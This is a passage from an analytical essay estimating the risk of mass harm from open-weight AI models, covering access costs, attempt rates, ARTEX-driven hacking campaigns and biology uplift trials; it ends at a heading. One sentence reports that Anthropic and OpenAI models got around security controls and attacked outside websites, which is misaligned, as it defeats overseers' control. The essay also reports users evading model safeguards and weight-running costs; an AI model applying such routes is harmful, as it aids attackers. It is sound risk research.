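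In some fields those refusals do very little. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did not block requests for help with offensive hacking. In an earlier assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, also helped with such requests and refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models in the comparison. So for hacking, a customer of a host that adds no protection already belongs in A. The answer may differ for other kinds of harm, which is another reason to estimate each kind separately.

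A host that offers an altered model and keeps no records is a more worrying possibility. Its customers would need neither technical skill nor a server, and A for that model could rise from several hundred million to a billion or more overnight. A single host like this would have about as much effect as a large fall in the price of chips. A closed model carries less of this risk because its developer can choose which hosts get a copy.

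### A model that fits on a personal computer

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. One of the smaller ones is Gemma 4 31B, which Google DeepMind released in April 2026. It has about 31 billion parameters. Stored at 4.5 bits each, similar to K3, they take up

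31 billion × 4.5 / 8 ≈ 17 billion bytes,

or 17 GB. This fits on a high-end gaming card with 24 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, with some space left for the text. The cheapest RTX 4090 on GPUTable cost 6 cents an hour to rent. Perhaps tens of millions of people own a computer that could run the model, and almost anyone who can pay for things online could rent one.

| Way of running a model | Hardware | Approximate cost | Who could pay (a guess) |
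|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on someone else's server | None | Cents per prompt | A billion or more |
| Kimi K3 on a rented server for six hours | 8 B300 chips | $430 | Several hundred million |
| Kimi K3 on a rented server for a year | 8 B300 chips | $630,000 | A few million |
| Gemma 4 31B on a rented gaming card | 1 card with 24 GB | From 6 cents an hour | A billion or more |
| Gemma 4 31B at home | 1 card with 24 GB | Electricity | Tens of millions who own one |

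People who run a model at home are also the hardest to notice. Renting a server creates a payment record and a customer account, and using a shared copy creates conversations that the host could read, but running a model at home leaves none of these records.

The guesses in the last column are upper limits on A, the number of people who could pay to run a model, and the attempt rate w has to describe the same group. Perhaps only a hundredth as many people actually run open-weight models, and w is probably higher among them than among everybody who could pay. Multiplying the large A by the smaller group's w greatly overestimates the number of attempts.

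### How long before a new ability is public

Gemma 4 31B is much weaker than K3, which is weaker than the best closed models. A single value of A for all open-weight models would therefore be misleading, and it is more useful to estimate A for a particular level of ability. That value jumps when the first open-weight model reaches the level, and again when a model small enough to run on a personal computer does.

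The research group Epoch AI measured the delay before the first of these jumps, the open-weight lag, using an index that combines scores on many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The two dates were four months apart on average. In an earlier analysis of 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

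"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI re-estimated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the estimates. When Epoch AI required the model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. By the stricter standard, it had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old, but it might have by the lenient one because the margins of error overlap so much.

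Epoch AI gives two reasons why even six months may underestimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve public scores. Closed developers also keep some of their best models private, and the index leaves out models without enough public results. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and finds that public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that researchers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and some hosts may serve a degraded version, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

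AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested hacking with 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and gave each model five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, from February. When the models had to carry out long attacks on simulated company networks without help, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long attacks. In AISI's tests of open-weight models from most of 2025, it was 6 to 10 months.

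AISI treats the result from the networks as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, none with active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them. AISI warns that the lag may change. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen, and no open-weight model it tested had matched those advances.

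Other measurements are broadly similar. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, which matches the result from AISI's short tasks. Overall, it put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. An October 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, listed in its *Open-weight models*, puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months. These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly and AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking shrank, but the two organizations measured different abilities in different ways.

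K3 shows how much the lag can vary between abilities. The Wire China reported that within a day of its launch in July, K3 took first place from Anthropic's best model on a well-known ranking for one kind of programming. In the joint British and American tests of offensive hacking, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. So anyone using the lag to estimate A, or how much time defenders have, should measure it for the specific ability they are concerned with.

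New abilities take longer to reach personal computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models in the world within a year. If that still holds, an ability that appears in a closed model in January would be in a large open-weight model by about the summer and on gaming computers by the following January. The comparison depends on benchmark scores, and small models may do worse at what the benchmarks leave out. In particular, they have less room for obscure facts, which could matter a great deal for some kinds of attack and hardly at all for others.

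None of these measurements involve a system that is superhuman in nearly all fields. If the first such system needed a thousand times as much memory as K3, renting a server to run it would cost more than $430, and A would start out quite small. The record so far suggests that A would not stay small for long, but that record covers only a few years.

### When only the recipe is public

If a developer instead keeps the weights secret but the training recipe becomes known, people who want the model must pay for a full training run.

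Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. It gives no figure for K3, which is larger and almost certainly took more. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to Featherless AI's *How to run Kimi K3 locally*. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter used, so K3 needs about 2.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, plus some extra for long texts. The computing power that trained K2.5 could therefore produce about 28 trillion tokens with K3, more than one person could read in many thousands of lifetimes.

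Suppose that a rented B300 performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second during training. Training K2.5 would then take 1.6 million chip-hours, or about $17 million at the November market price. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would cost about $200 million by the same calculation. Neither sum includes failed runs, data or salaries. Perhaps 100,000 people and organisations could raise $17 million, but nearly all of them would have to hire engineers able to manage the training, and those engineers might ask what it was for. The number who could actually train such a model is probably in the thousands.

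So a public recipe gives a much smaller A than public weights, at least initially. But one of those thousands might publish the resulting weights, and then the recipe's smaller A would no longer matter. If the new part of the recipe is a better final stage of training, people could also apply it to an existing open-weight model and skip most of the expense.

The cost of following a recipe also falls over time because of algorithmic progress, which means that researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, while DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, took less than a sixth of that and scored 7 points higher on Epoch AI's index. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a $17 million training run would cost about $500,000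 after five years and $17,000 after ten, even if chip prices stayed the same.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of falling training costs. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability, which they call the access effect, and anyone with a fixed budget can train a better model, which they call the performance effect. Because both happen together, the largest spenders tend to reach new abilities first and stay ahead, while older abilities spread to everyone else.

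Which effect matters more depends on why an ability is dangerous. If a certain level of skill in biology is enough to cause a pandemic, the access effect determines how many people have that skill, regardless of whether someone else has a better model. If an attack succeeds only when the attacker's model is better than the defender's, the performance effect gives some protection, because the best-funded defenders would keep their lead.

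Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, makes catching up even cheaper. It doesn't require the stronger model's weights or recipe, only the answers its owner sells to customers. Distillation probably has limits, because if a closed model refuses to help with hacking, nobody can train on its answers about hacking. This could explain why K3 does so well at ordinary programming and so much worse at attacks. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak hacking results, but the pattern is not proof, since the developer could also have cared more about programming.

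Closed developers can try to prevent distillation by closing suspicious accounts, but they might also choose to allow it. Hedlin proposes that they sell distillation rights to American companies that make open-weight models, so that the United States can compete with China on such models. This would probably shorten the open-weight lag. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can stop others from distilling it into smaller models, which helps explain why abilities reach personal computers so quickly.

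### Whether computing power limits a single person

People who are less worried about public weights sometimes argue that scarce computing power would still limit misuse. A lone attacker might have the same model as a large company, but the company could run a million copies of it and the attacker only a few. How much this limits the attacker depends on what they want the model to do.

Cost hardly limits who can get advice from the model. A long conversation costs a few dollars at most on a shared copy, and $430 pays for an evening of private use of one of the largest open-weight models. Attackers also don't each have to pay, since anyone who gets a useful plan from the model can pass it on.

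Small autonomous operations are cheap as well. In one of AISI's simulated networks, the attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which at the developers' advertised prices cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both models got stuck before finishing, but an attacker with a few thousand dollars could afford many attempts. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

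Hardware becomes a real limit when an attack requires many copies of a model running at once. Runpod's K3 server comfortably handles 16 long tasks at a time. A thousand tasks would need 63 such servers, which would cost about $4,500 an hour, or $40 million a year. Few individuals have that much money, and a rental company would probably notice an order for 500 scarce chips. Bengio's system that recruits people, manages them and keeps going for months might operate on this scale. A single extremist could not pay for it, but a government or a rich cult could.

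Cheaper models would weaken the limit. Running a thousand of AISI's test attacks a day would cost $46,000 with GLM-5.2 but about $1,200 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. A very capable system might also cover its own running costs by earning money online, or avoid them by breaking into other people's servers and running there. A small budget would then be enough to start a large operation, and its eventual size would depend little on the attacker's own wealth. No open-weight model has been reliable enough to do this easily, but a system superhuman in nearly all fields presumably would be.

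Superhuman advice might also be expensive. Models often do better when they run longer on a problem, and the first answers that no human expert could give might take a large cluster several days to produce. The number of people who could get such answers would then be closer to the number who could afford a large operation, at least until costs fell.

An estimate should therefore use more than one value of A for the same model. For a model like K3, several hundred million people could get private advice for an evening. Perhaps tens of thousands of actors, mostly companies and governments, could keep a thousand copies working for a year.

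## Estimating how many people would try

Several hundred million people could afford to use a model like K3 for an evening, and almost none of them would use it to plan a massacre. An estimate of w, the share who would try in a given year, could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, compared with perhaps a factor of ten for A.

Surveys don't help much. If one person in a million were willing to kill on a huge scale, a survey of 10,000 people would probably reach none of them, but it would reach plenty of people who gave a shocking answer as a joke. Anyone serious would also have good reason to lie. Police records are limited too, because police often stop plots early and keep the details secret. History mostly shows what people did with the weapons they could get. The best approach is to look at several groups whose violence can be roughly counted, work out whether each would make the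 estimate too high or too low, and accept a wide range.

### Torres's types

In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. Someone who wants human extinction must be willing to die and want everyone else dead too. Torres thinks this excludes nearly all states and political terrorists. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone.

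The two articles describe these types:

- **Idiosyncratic actors** have a private grievance. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. Marvin Heemeyer, a welder in a zoning dispute, flattened buildings in his Colorado town with an armoured bulldozer in 2004.
- **Ecoterrorists** want to save nature from people. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010, wanted humans to stop having children. Kaczynski wanted industrial civilisation to collapse but did not seek extinction.
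- **Apocalyptic terrorists** believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the main example.
- **Negative utilitarians** hold that morality consists in minimising suffering, which some versions of the view would achieve by ending all life. Torres gives no case of anyone acting on this.
- **Rogue states** might wreck civilisation while trying to rule it, but none has sought extinction.
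- **Superintelligent AI** with aims of its own has no historical case either, and it does not belong in a count of people.

The cases are weaker evidence than they look. Torres thinks that Harris, Klebold and Lee would probably have pressed the button, but nobody can know that, and Heemeyer apparently went out of his way not to hurt anyone. Torres also notes that no notable group has combined mass suicide with a wish to kill everybody else. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who died in 1997 killed only themselves, and Aum expected its own followers to survive. So no known group has seriously tried to cause human extinction.

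Extinction is an extreme threshold, though. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) lists four aims such people might have: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a global or apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. The political groups that Torres sets aside have no interest in extinction, but many have been willing to kill fifty people, which counts as a catastrophe under the American state laws mentioned earlier. These groups would make up most of the people counted for a harm of that size, so the value of w for fifty deaths may be hundreds of times the value for a million.

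The number of people who hold apocalyptic beliefs is a poor guide to how many would act on them. Torres cites a 2010 poll in which 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. That is over a hundred million people, and practically none of them has tried to hasten his return. Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to produce more apocalyptic and ecological terrorism. That may be right, in which case w is rising, but nobody knows by how much.

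### Aum Shinrikyo

No other private group has come as close to what Bengio feared. Aum's doctrine mixed Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a third world war that only the cult and people with great karma would survive. In March 1995 members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. Torres gives the toll as 12 dead and up to 5,000 sickened. (Other counts reach 14, because some victims died later.)

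Torres reads the attack as an attempt to start the apocalypse, but its immediate purpose seems to have been to disrupt police raids that the cult was expecting. Still, the cult had begun its weapons programme years earlier, and that programme is hard to explain without its apocalyptic doctrine.

Aum had far more resources than a lone attacker would have. It had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, hundreds of millions of dollars by most estimates, its own land and companies, and members with advanced degrees in science. The police were slow to investigate a registered religion. Even so, its repeated attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, and its chemical attacks killed a tiny fraction of the number it had hoped for.

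Much of Aum Shinrikyo's failure was organisational. A small inner circle ran the weapons work in secret, so competent outsiders could not check it. Loyalty to Asahara counted for more than skill, and disagreeing with him was dangerous. The cult moved from one ambitious project to another without finishing them, and it carried out its most famous attack in a hurry. These problems are normal for any group that needs many people to commit an atrocity, because any recruit might be incompetent or go to the police.

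Aum is one attempt in about fifty years of modern terrorism, if a group counts as one actor. That rate is very low, but a group like Aum needed a charismatic leader, thousands of donors and a staff of obedient scientists before it could start. If a public model could do the scientists' work, a much smaller and less stable group could make an attempt, and there are far more such groups.

### Counting from past killings

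Mass murder happens often enough that we can roughly estimate its rate. The inputs below are round figures, meant only to find the order of magnitude.

In recent years the United States has had around half a dozen public shootings a year in which the attacker killed four or more people. In a population of 340 million, that is

6 / 340 million ≈ 2 per 100 million people a year.

Many of these attackers wanted revenge on a particular school or workplace and had no wish to kill strangers in another country. If one in ten would have killed thousands given an equally easy way, the rate falls to 2 per billion. The United States also has more such shootings than most rich countries, so the worldwide rate would be lower still.

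Terrorism gives a similar starting point. Over recent decades there have been perhaps five terrorist attacks a year that killed at least 100 people, many of them in civil wars. If 20 people knowingly took part in each, then

5 × 20 / 8 billion ≈ 1 per 80 million people a year.

By Torres's reasoning, most of them had political goals that killing far more people would have ruined. If one in a hundred would have gone on to kill millions, the rate is about one in 8 billion a year, or one person a year worldwide.

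Both calculations leave out people who wanted to commit mass murder but could not, since someone with no weapon, skill or accomplices does not appear in any count of attacks. Even when an attack happens, the death toll can be far lower than the attacker wanted. At Columbine, Harris and Klebold put propane bombs in the school cafeteria, which held 488 students, according to Torres. The bombs failed to explode, so the attack counts as 13 murders, although the two had been ready to kill several hundred people.

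One way to correct for this is to look at people who have the means all the time. An airline pilot could kill a hundred or more passengers on any working day. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight deliberately flew it into a mountain and killed all 150 people on board. Investigators have blamed a pilot's deliberate act for something like six airliner crashes in the past 40 years, though a few of those findings are disputed. With an average of perhaps 200,000 airline pilots over that time,

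6 / (200,000 × 40) ≈ 1 per 1.3 million pilots a year.

This is about forty times the American rate of public mass shootings, even though airlines screen pilots for health and reliability. Ready access to a plane probably explains some of the difference. But the rate should not be applied directly to AI, because most of these pilots seem to have wanted to die, with the passengers' deaths incidental, and the act took minutes. A suicidal person who would crash a plane on a terrible day might never spend months planning to kill strangers.

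For attempts to kill thousands of people or more, these figures suggest that w is between about one in 10 billion and one in a million a year. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If one in a million did, and each acted once in fifty years, w would be one in 50 million a year, which is within this range. With 300 million people able to run the model, the range implies between one attempt every 33 years and 300 attempts a year. The middle of the range, from one in a billion to one in 10 million, seems more likely than either end and implies 0.3 to 30 attempts a year.

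That is still a factor of a hundred, and much of it depends on what the model can do. If the model only gives advice, an attempt takes patience, and rates like those for organised terrorism are more relevant. If it can carry out the whole plan after one instruction, giving that instruction takes even less time than crashing a plane. A more capable model would therefore raise w as well as s, even if nobody became more hateful, so an analyst can't use the same w for every model.

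### Amodei on motive and ability

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a reason to expect more attempts than the past record suggests. He starts from Joy's point that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and adds that the two may be negatively correlated. A person capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill as many people as possible, but can manage a school shooting at most.

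Amodei mentions three exceptions: Kaczynski, Aum, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters. None of them used a contagious agent, which he attributes to a lack of ability. He fears that a sufficiently good AI would give a loner the ability of a virologist without the virologist's reasons to refrain. He thinks there may be many such people, and that one of them would eventually kill millions if doing so became easy.

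The argument is right that the behaviour of people with dangerous skills is a bad guide to what others would do with the same skills. If experts are ten times less inclined to mass murder than the average person, applying their attempt rate to the public makes the estimate ten times too low.

The experts' good record is also less reassuring than it seems, because there are so few of them. Take Esvelt's figure of 30,000 people with the relevant laboratory skills and suppose that one in a million of them tried to start a pandemic each year, which is the top of the range above. Over 30 years the expected number of attempts would be

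30,000 × 30 / 1,000,000 = 0.9,

so the chance of seeing none at all would be about 41 per cent. Thirty quiet years would be unsurprising even if w were that high. If 300 million people had the same skills and the same w, they would make 300 attempts a year.

But the pilots' cases suggest that some people with good careers have both the ability and the motive. If the negative correlation is weaker than Amodei believes, giving the ability to everyone else would still greatly increase the number of people who have it, but would not raise the average w by much.

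Amodei himself raises what he considers the best objection, which is that the people a model could in principle help most may not want to use it for a biological attack. Such an attack might infect the attacker, lacks the appeal of a military-style assault, and is hard to aim at a chosen enemy. Following a model's instructions for months may also take more patience than most disturbed people have.

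He replies that this is weak protection, because motives change and ideological terrorists can be extremely patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Future weapons might also be more selective, which would attract people who are put off by indiscriminate ones. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he expects a serious risk once millions of people have had the ability for a few years. That seems reasonable, though the objection still lowers the estimate. If nine out of ten would-be killers lack the patience, w for a model that only advises is a tenth of what it would be if wanting to kill were enough. This reduction would not apply to a model that did the work itself.

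Amodei has a commercial interest here, since Anthropic sells access to closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. But his argument about motive concerns AI that people rent, and it applies to any widely available model with weak safeguards.

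### Whether small attacks would come first

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander calls himself neutral on open weights and expects that they will probably prove unsustainable. He opposes spending political effort on a ban now, partly because he thinks bioterrorists are rare and mostly very bad at carrying out attacks. On Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist events, the median number of deaths in incidents not involving a state is zero, and the list omits people whom police caught before they released anything.

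This is better evidence about s than about w. It shows that attempts usually fail, but the failed attempts also show that some people try even when their chances are terrible. The median also doesn't reflect the cases that matter most. If 99 attempts kill nobody and the hundredth kills a million people, the median is still zero.

Alexander's other reason is that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two. Governments are reluctant to prepare for disasters but quick to react to them, and he expects them to panic and ban everything after those two deaths. He does not find it plausible that attackers could wipe out whole towns every week while the government did nothing.

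The strongest counterargument, which Alexander raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If there are r AI-assisted attempts a year and the interval lasts t years, the chance of no warning is exp(−r × t). With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, that is 61 per cent. With two attempts a year and an interval of three years, it is 0.2 per cent. Alexander thinks AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would make the second case more likely. Even if it doesn't, he thinks hacking alone will alarm people enough.

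A high w has a strange advantage, because more attempts mean an earlier warning, but only if somebody notices them. An attempt that kills nobody may look like any other failure, and if the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, investigators might never learn that AI was involved. The idea of gradual doubling also fits contagious diseases poorly. An outbreak that dies out after two cases and one that reaches millions can start from similar attempts, so the first successful attempt might cause a large disaster before the small one that Alexander is counting on has happened.

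The larger problem is that a ban cannot remove copies people already have, so the warning has to come before anyone publishes the weights of a model that makes the terrible attack possible. If the first alarming attack uses a weak model, a ban could still prevent the release of a stronger one, but once the strong model is on thousands of hard drives, a ban comes too late to affect A.

Events in late 2026 partly support Alexander's prediction about hacking. Ding and Anderson reported in November that the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models, and Alibaba announced its latest flagship without releasing the weights. No catastrophe prompted these steps. But DeepSeek's earlier models remain popular with hackers, who can keep using them.

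### What attackers have done so far

Those hackers have provided the clearest evidence of misuse. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign by Vapor Panda, an espionage group with links to China. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations' networks.

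The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model. A public program called ARTEX gave the model tools and divided the work among several copies, while a human operator chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions. (Hackers can run DeepSeek's weights themselves or pay for a hosted copy, and only the first strictly requires public weights.)

The AI framework ARTEX helps show how quickly people with harmful aims adopt a new tool. Its developer published it in July 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies continued to spread. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that by November Microsoft had seen at least six groups using it, some sponsored by states and others seeking money.

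Some of the users were not experts. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, CrowdStrike attributed ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions to probably one person. The FBI said about 67,000 people had data stolen in those attacks, and warned that the program lets people with very little technical skill run complicated operations. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX installations exposed to the internet, but this isn't a count of attackers, because one person can run several installations and security professionals use such programs to test their own systems.

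Cost still affected which model people chose. Researchers quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* in August had not recorded an incident involving Kimi K3, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. Since $430 pays for an evening, hackers probably avoided it because constant use would be expensive and a cheaper model was good enough.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Three cases involved dangerous viruses, and the other two involved toxins or venoms. The users were working scientists, several with links to state programmes, who had got around Anthropic's ban on access from their countries. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and all five projects could have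 had medical uses.

None of the five resembles Amodei's disturbed loner. They show that skilled researchers want good models badly enough to evade controls, and that a developer often cannot infer intent from a technical question. Anthropic mentions the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. In a case like that, far fewer people mean to build a weapon than help to build one.

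Nobody can estimate w from the number of accounts a company closes, either. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and one person can open thousands of accounts. The five biological cases are known only because Anthropic can monitor Claude, and no developer can monitor a downloaded model.

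### Why criminals are a poor guide

Within weeks of ARTEX's appearance, people were using it for harm, but most of them wanted money or secrets. The rush to use it is therefore a poor guide to how many people would attempt mass killing. Mass death would be a disaster for both thieves and spies. A thief needs living victims who can pay, working banks, and police who have more urgent things to do, while a spy needs the foreign ministry to keep sending emails.

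Crime for profit can also grow in ways that mass murder doesn't. Thieves can reinvest what they steal. The Vanguard USA describes an ARTEX campaign, discovered by Amazon, in which hackers stole access to AI services and used it to find more credentials to steal. If a tool halves the cost of fraud, many more frauds become worth committing. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible gains no money to reinvest and may make only one attempt. A tenfold increase in cybercrime would therefore be weak evidence of a tenfold increase in w for mass death.

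Criminals are still good evidence about the other parts of the estimate. They show that safeguards on open-weight models do little to stop a motivated person, which bears on A, and that unskilled people can get results, which bears on s. For a harm such as crippling a hospital network, they also count toward w, because an extortionist might do it for a ransom.

### Extortion and carelessness

Extortionists are the criminals most likely to cause mass harm, because they profit from being able to do something terrible. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective who stole data and threatened to publish it. At one energy company, they claimed they could control the current in car chargers in customers' homes. Whether or not the claim was true, they were threatening people's physical safety for money.

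An extortionist who threatens a city would prefer to be paid and never carry out the threat. But the threat has to be believable, so he may actually build the weapon, and he may use it if the city refuses or lose control of it before then. Suppose that ten people would attempt this for every one who simply wanted mass death, and that one in twenty of them ended up causing the harm he had threatened. The ten would add 10 × 1/20 = 0.5 to the count, an increase of half. (Both numbers are invented, and the proportion of extortionists could be much higher for a weapon that is easy to switch off.)

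Careless people don't belong in w, but they may outnumber everyone who does. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by accident. The expected number of accidents per decade is five, and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent. Both the button and the 1 per cent are made up, but professionals do make mistakes of this general kind. Torres mentions a laboratory at the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly bird-flu strain. Ding and Anderson note that in the summer of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had got around security controls and attacked outside websites. Hobbyists running a similar model at home would probably be less careful than either company.

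The estimate should give accidents their own term, with its own value for access (A). Someone who wants to commit mass murder has to find a copy of the model without effective safeguards, but a careless person may cause harm even with the safeguards in place, because an ordinary-looking request wouldn't trigger a refusal. For accidents, A therefore includes everyone who runs the model.

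## Judging how much the model adds to an attempt

Even 300 attempts a year would do no mass harm if they all failed. How many succeed depends on the chance of success (s), and uplift is the increase in a person's s that comes from using the model. Studies usually report uplift as a ratio, so the added risk depends on the person's chance of success without the model. A tenfold uplift from 5 per cent adds 50,000 times as much risk per attempt as a tenfold uplift from one in a million.

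Researchers measure only parts of s, mostly in biology and hacking. No study can measure s itself, since that would mean letting people try to cause mass harm.

### Exams, jobs and trials

The easiest measurement is to give the model an exam. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes a score of about 87 per cent for OpenAI's model o1 on a test of theory relevant to weapons, against 60 per cent for human experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model on a test of practical troubleshooting in virology did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists.

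Suppose that a person's chance of success is s = k × r, where k is the chance that they arrive at a sound plan and r is the chance that they then manage everything else. Perfect advice raises k to 1, so advice can multiply s by at most 1/k. If one novice in twenty would have found a sound plan anyway, perfect advice makes novices twenty times as likely to succeed, which raises a chance of one in a million to one in 50,000. Exam scores show how close a model comes to giving perfect advice, but they don't measure r.

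Testers can also give the model a job to finish. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), the model uses software tools to work through tasks that need both biology and programming. The leading models match or beat human experts. This is better evidence than an exam, because the model has to do the work as well as describe it. But the test has no human user, so it can't show how much a beginner would achieve with the model.

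Trials with real people can measure how much a model adds. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Some novices worked with AI, some with only the internet, and ten alternated between the two. They were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favour the novices. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

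The AI alone often did better than the novices using it, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use it well. A trial of assisted novices can therefore underestimate what a system would achieve if its user let it work alone.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Someone who answers four times as many questions correctly is not necessarily four times as likely to succeed at hands-on work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. In the summer of 2025, the participants could use an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the rest could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without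 the filters that normally block dangerous topics.

The tasks were standard techniques that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught the participants or gave them protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the results did not know which group had produced them.

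Hong and colleagues decided in advance to count how many people completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group 4 of 77 did so (5.2 per cent), and in the internet group 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence either way. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. Afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

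For the core sequence, the same model gave an uplift of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Compounding that figure of 1.42 over three tasks would give 2.9. One possible reason for the difference is that the same capable people tended to pass several tasks, so the tasks were not independent.

The participants' chats help explain the small effect. The AI gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA it often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents, errors that a beginner is unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, apparently because watching somebody handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into text.

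### How far the trial can be trusted

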